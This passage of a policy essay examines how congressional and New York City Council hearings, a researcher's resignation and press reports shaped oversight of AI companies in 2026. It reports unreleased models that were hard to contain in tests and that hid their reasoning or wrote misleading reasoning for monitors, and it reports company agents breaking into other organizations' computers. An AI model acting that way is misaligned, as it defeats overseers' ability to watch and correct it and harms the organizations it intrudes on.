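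The criticism recurred in 33.3 percent of cases with a hearing and 40.9 percent of those without one, a relative reduction of about 18.5 percent. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented about 47 repeat problems a year.

The result is encouraging but has several weaknesses:

- Congress did not choose its hearings at random. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure everything that might explain the difference, such as how much donors or interest groups cared.
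- He sorted the criticisms into 42 broad subjects, so a hearing on one grant program could count as a hearing on another at the same agency.
- A criticism may disappear because auditors and editorial writers have moved on, even if the agency has not fixed the problem.
- For the most politically prominent subjects, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent and was not statistically significant. AI safety would probably belong in that group.

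The study is also difficult to apply to AI companies because, unlike agencies, they don't get their budgets and legal powers from Congress. Feinstein thinks hearings work largely because agencies fear that Congress will legislate if they don't improve. He argues that committees hold fewer hearings when this threat is not credible, since a committee can criticize an agency but needs the full Congress to punish it. He notes, however, that embarrassment or staff changes could also explain his results.

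If Feinstein is right about the threat, a hearing on AI should have less effect while companies expect Congress to stay deadlocked. The committee might do better to question an agency that already has authority over the company.

Studies of how congressional hearings affect companies mostly measure share prices. *A source of new information*, a thesis at the University of Texas, examined 99 listed companies whose representatives testified at 117 hearings on business regulation from 2000 to 2005. Testimony tended to lower a company's share price, especially if the company was politically sensitive or the hearing was in the Senate.

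A later study of Fortune 500 companies by Jason Ridge and colleagues found instead that investors responded well to testimony, according to the University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*. Hostile questioning of a senior witness even seemed to help, perhaps because investors looked into the dispute and decided the company would survive it. Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* adds that media coverage made no significant difference.

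The two studies covered different companies, which may explain the disagreement. Neither shows whether companies behaved better afterwards. Facebook's shares rose 4.5 percent on the first day that Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018. Investors may have liked his performance or concluded that Congress would do little. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its investors could react to a hearing in the same way.

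Symbolic hearings can have some effect too. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) describes oversight as both a symbol and a signal, and finds that Congress oversees the executive branch more often than scholars had thought. A company may take a hearing seriously as a sign that lawmakers are preparing to act, even if the members of Congress holding it are mainly performing for voters.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

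Jacob Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Events then moved quickly:

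- **September 9:** Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.
- **September 10:** News broke that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI and cited Coxon's resignation.
- **Mid-September:** The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down.
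- **September 24:** The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, urged President Trump to work with China on AI testing and incident reporting.
- **Late September:** Trump signed an agreement under which AI companies would take voluntary safety steps. The Senate talks stalled.
- **October 5:** Coxon testified to the New York City Council.

Congress had little to do with the first part of this sequence. Coxon posted his warning publicly instead of taking evidence to a committee, and the warning was mainly his judgment of where the companies were heading. Within days, before Congress had held a hearing or a vote on his claims, the executives agreed on the need to slow down. They may have feared regulation, but they also had to consider their own staff. Two current Anthropic employees had already publicly backed Coxon.

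There is better evidence that the publicity affected Congress. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a Semafor report in which people who knew about the Senate negotiations said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill. These people were probably well informed, but they spoke anonymously and only two days after he resigned. Three senators are unlikely to have worked out a complicated bill from scratch in that time, so his resignation more likely gave them a reason to hurry.

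The News International argues that Coxon succeeded where prominent insiders such as Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike had failed because Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague still at Anthropic, confirmed his concerns within hours. It adds that Cruz had tried for the past year to stop states from regulating AI, and had lost 99–1. Hubinger's support must have helped, but the summer's break-ins may matter more. Earlier insiders had warned about what AI might do one day, while Coxon's readers had just learned that agents from both companies had entered other organizations' computers.

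Congress used the attention to start negotiations and an investigation, but neither had produced a law or public findings by early December. Fear of a bill may have encouraged the companies to sign Trump's voluntary agreement, though it is hard to tell. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that the agreement largely let the companies police themselves.

### The New York City Council hearing

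Coxon appeared at the request of Council Speaker Julie Menin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already accepted. The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI after the company ignored several invitations. SpaceXAI replied to the subpoena but was not expected to send anyone, according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026).

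A city council got three companies to testify publicly by threatening to compel them, two months after House Democrats failed to get a hearing. The Democrats had wanted chief executives, but the companies sent policy staff and, in Anthropic's case, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) records a session of just over ten hours with 106 speakers. Coxon said that on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified.

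When Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that even 1 percent would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best." Dwyer had also said that developers should not train a model without a very strong case that they could keep it under human control. That statement was more useful than a percentage, because an insider or a committee could later compare it with what OpenAI did.

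The Council was considering bills to require outside approval of some AI systems used in the city and to give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay. Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. An insider who can't find an interested committee in Congress can try a city or state instead, though a city council has limited authority over a company based in California.

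### The alarms in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) described the concerns of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could fix these problems or whether the companies should stop training new models.

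The companies did not deny that the risks were serious. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, although some of them may have relied on the same colleagues or documents. A committee would need at least one source to talk to its staff, and preferably to supply the results of a containment test, before it could establish which models had failed and what managers did next.

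*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that several senators had responded by the following day. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside AI companies. Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress must act. Sanders repeated his demand for a pause, which he had wanted since September, so the report did not change his position. These were public statements, not subpoenas or votes. Kelly's proposal would give outsiders the regular access that Congress now lacks.

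The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus formed five days before the Axios report, with 26 founding members and three co-chairs. Its launch statement, Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), relied mainly on the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. One co-chair, Don Beyer, also mentioned growing warnings from the companies' leaders and researchers.

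Seven of the founding members are Republicans, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Whitesides told Politico that he wanted the caucus to be a "conduit" for bringing legislation to the House floor (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). On the day of the launch, Beyer and two founding members outlined their own bill (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

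The caucus has no formal powers, but it plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members after serious incidents. It also plans to give members who are not on a relevant committee a way to contribute. It could help an insider find an interested Republican and a Democrat on the right committee. Because the caucus plans to work with developers, the insider should ask, before sharing a document, who will see it.

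### The costs of relying on attention

Public attention rarely lasts. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle," in which people become alarmed about a problem, discover how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest. The three largest television networks ran 108 evening news stories on Firestone or tire safety in the summer of 2000, but most people had stopped paying attention by the time the safety agency fell behind. The February 2002 hearing was valuable because House members returned to the subject after it had left the news.

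The Senate's push for a safety bill lost momentum in less than three weeks, although the danger remained. An insider can help a committee return to the subject by saving some evidence for later, but this is wrong if the evidence concerns an immediate danger.

A hearing can also substitute for action. Members get television coverage for questioning an executive whether or not they later draft a bill, and the executive can promise to do better. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 about the company's research on harm to teenagers. Members of both parties praised her. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. State attorneys general opened an investigation a month after her testimony, and dozens of them sued the company in 2023. Facebook paused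 work on a version of Instagram for children, one of its best-known concessions, about a week before Haugen testified, when the press was already publishing her documents.

The most dramatic warning may also distract from more useful evidence. Menin's question about the probability of catastrophe led to an argument about tone. Asking which tests OpenAI had run without monitoring in July would have been less memorable, but someone could have checked the answer.

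Companies can shape the agenda too. They have lobbyists, research staff and executives whom reporters want to interview, and they sometimes publicize the dangers of their own products. Skeptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, though Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt." When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Such limits might be good policy, but proposing them also shifts the discussion from what OpenAI did in July to what every developer should do next.

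Some people in the industry want companies to keep their most capable models internal and give outsiders access only through particular products. That would reduce the risk of public misuse, but make a covert test like GAO's impossible and leave Congress more dependent on insiders.
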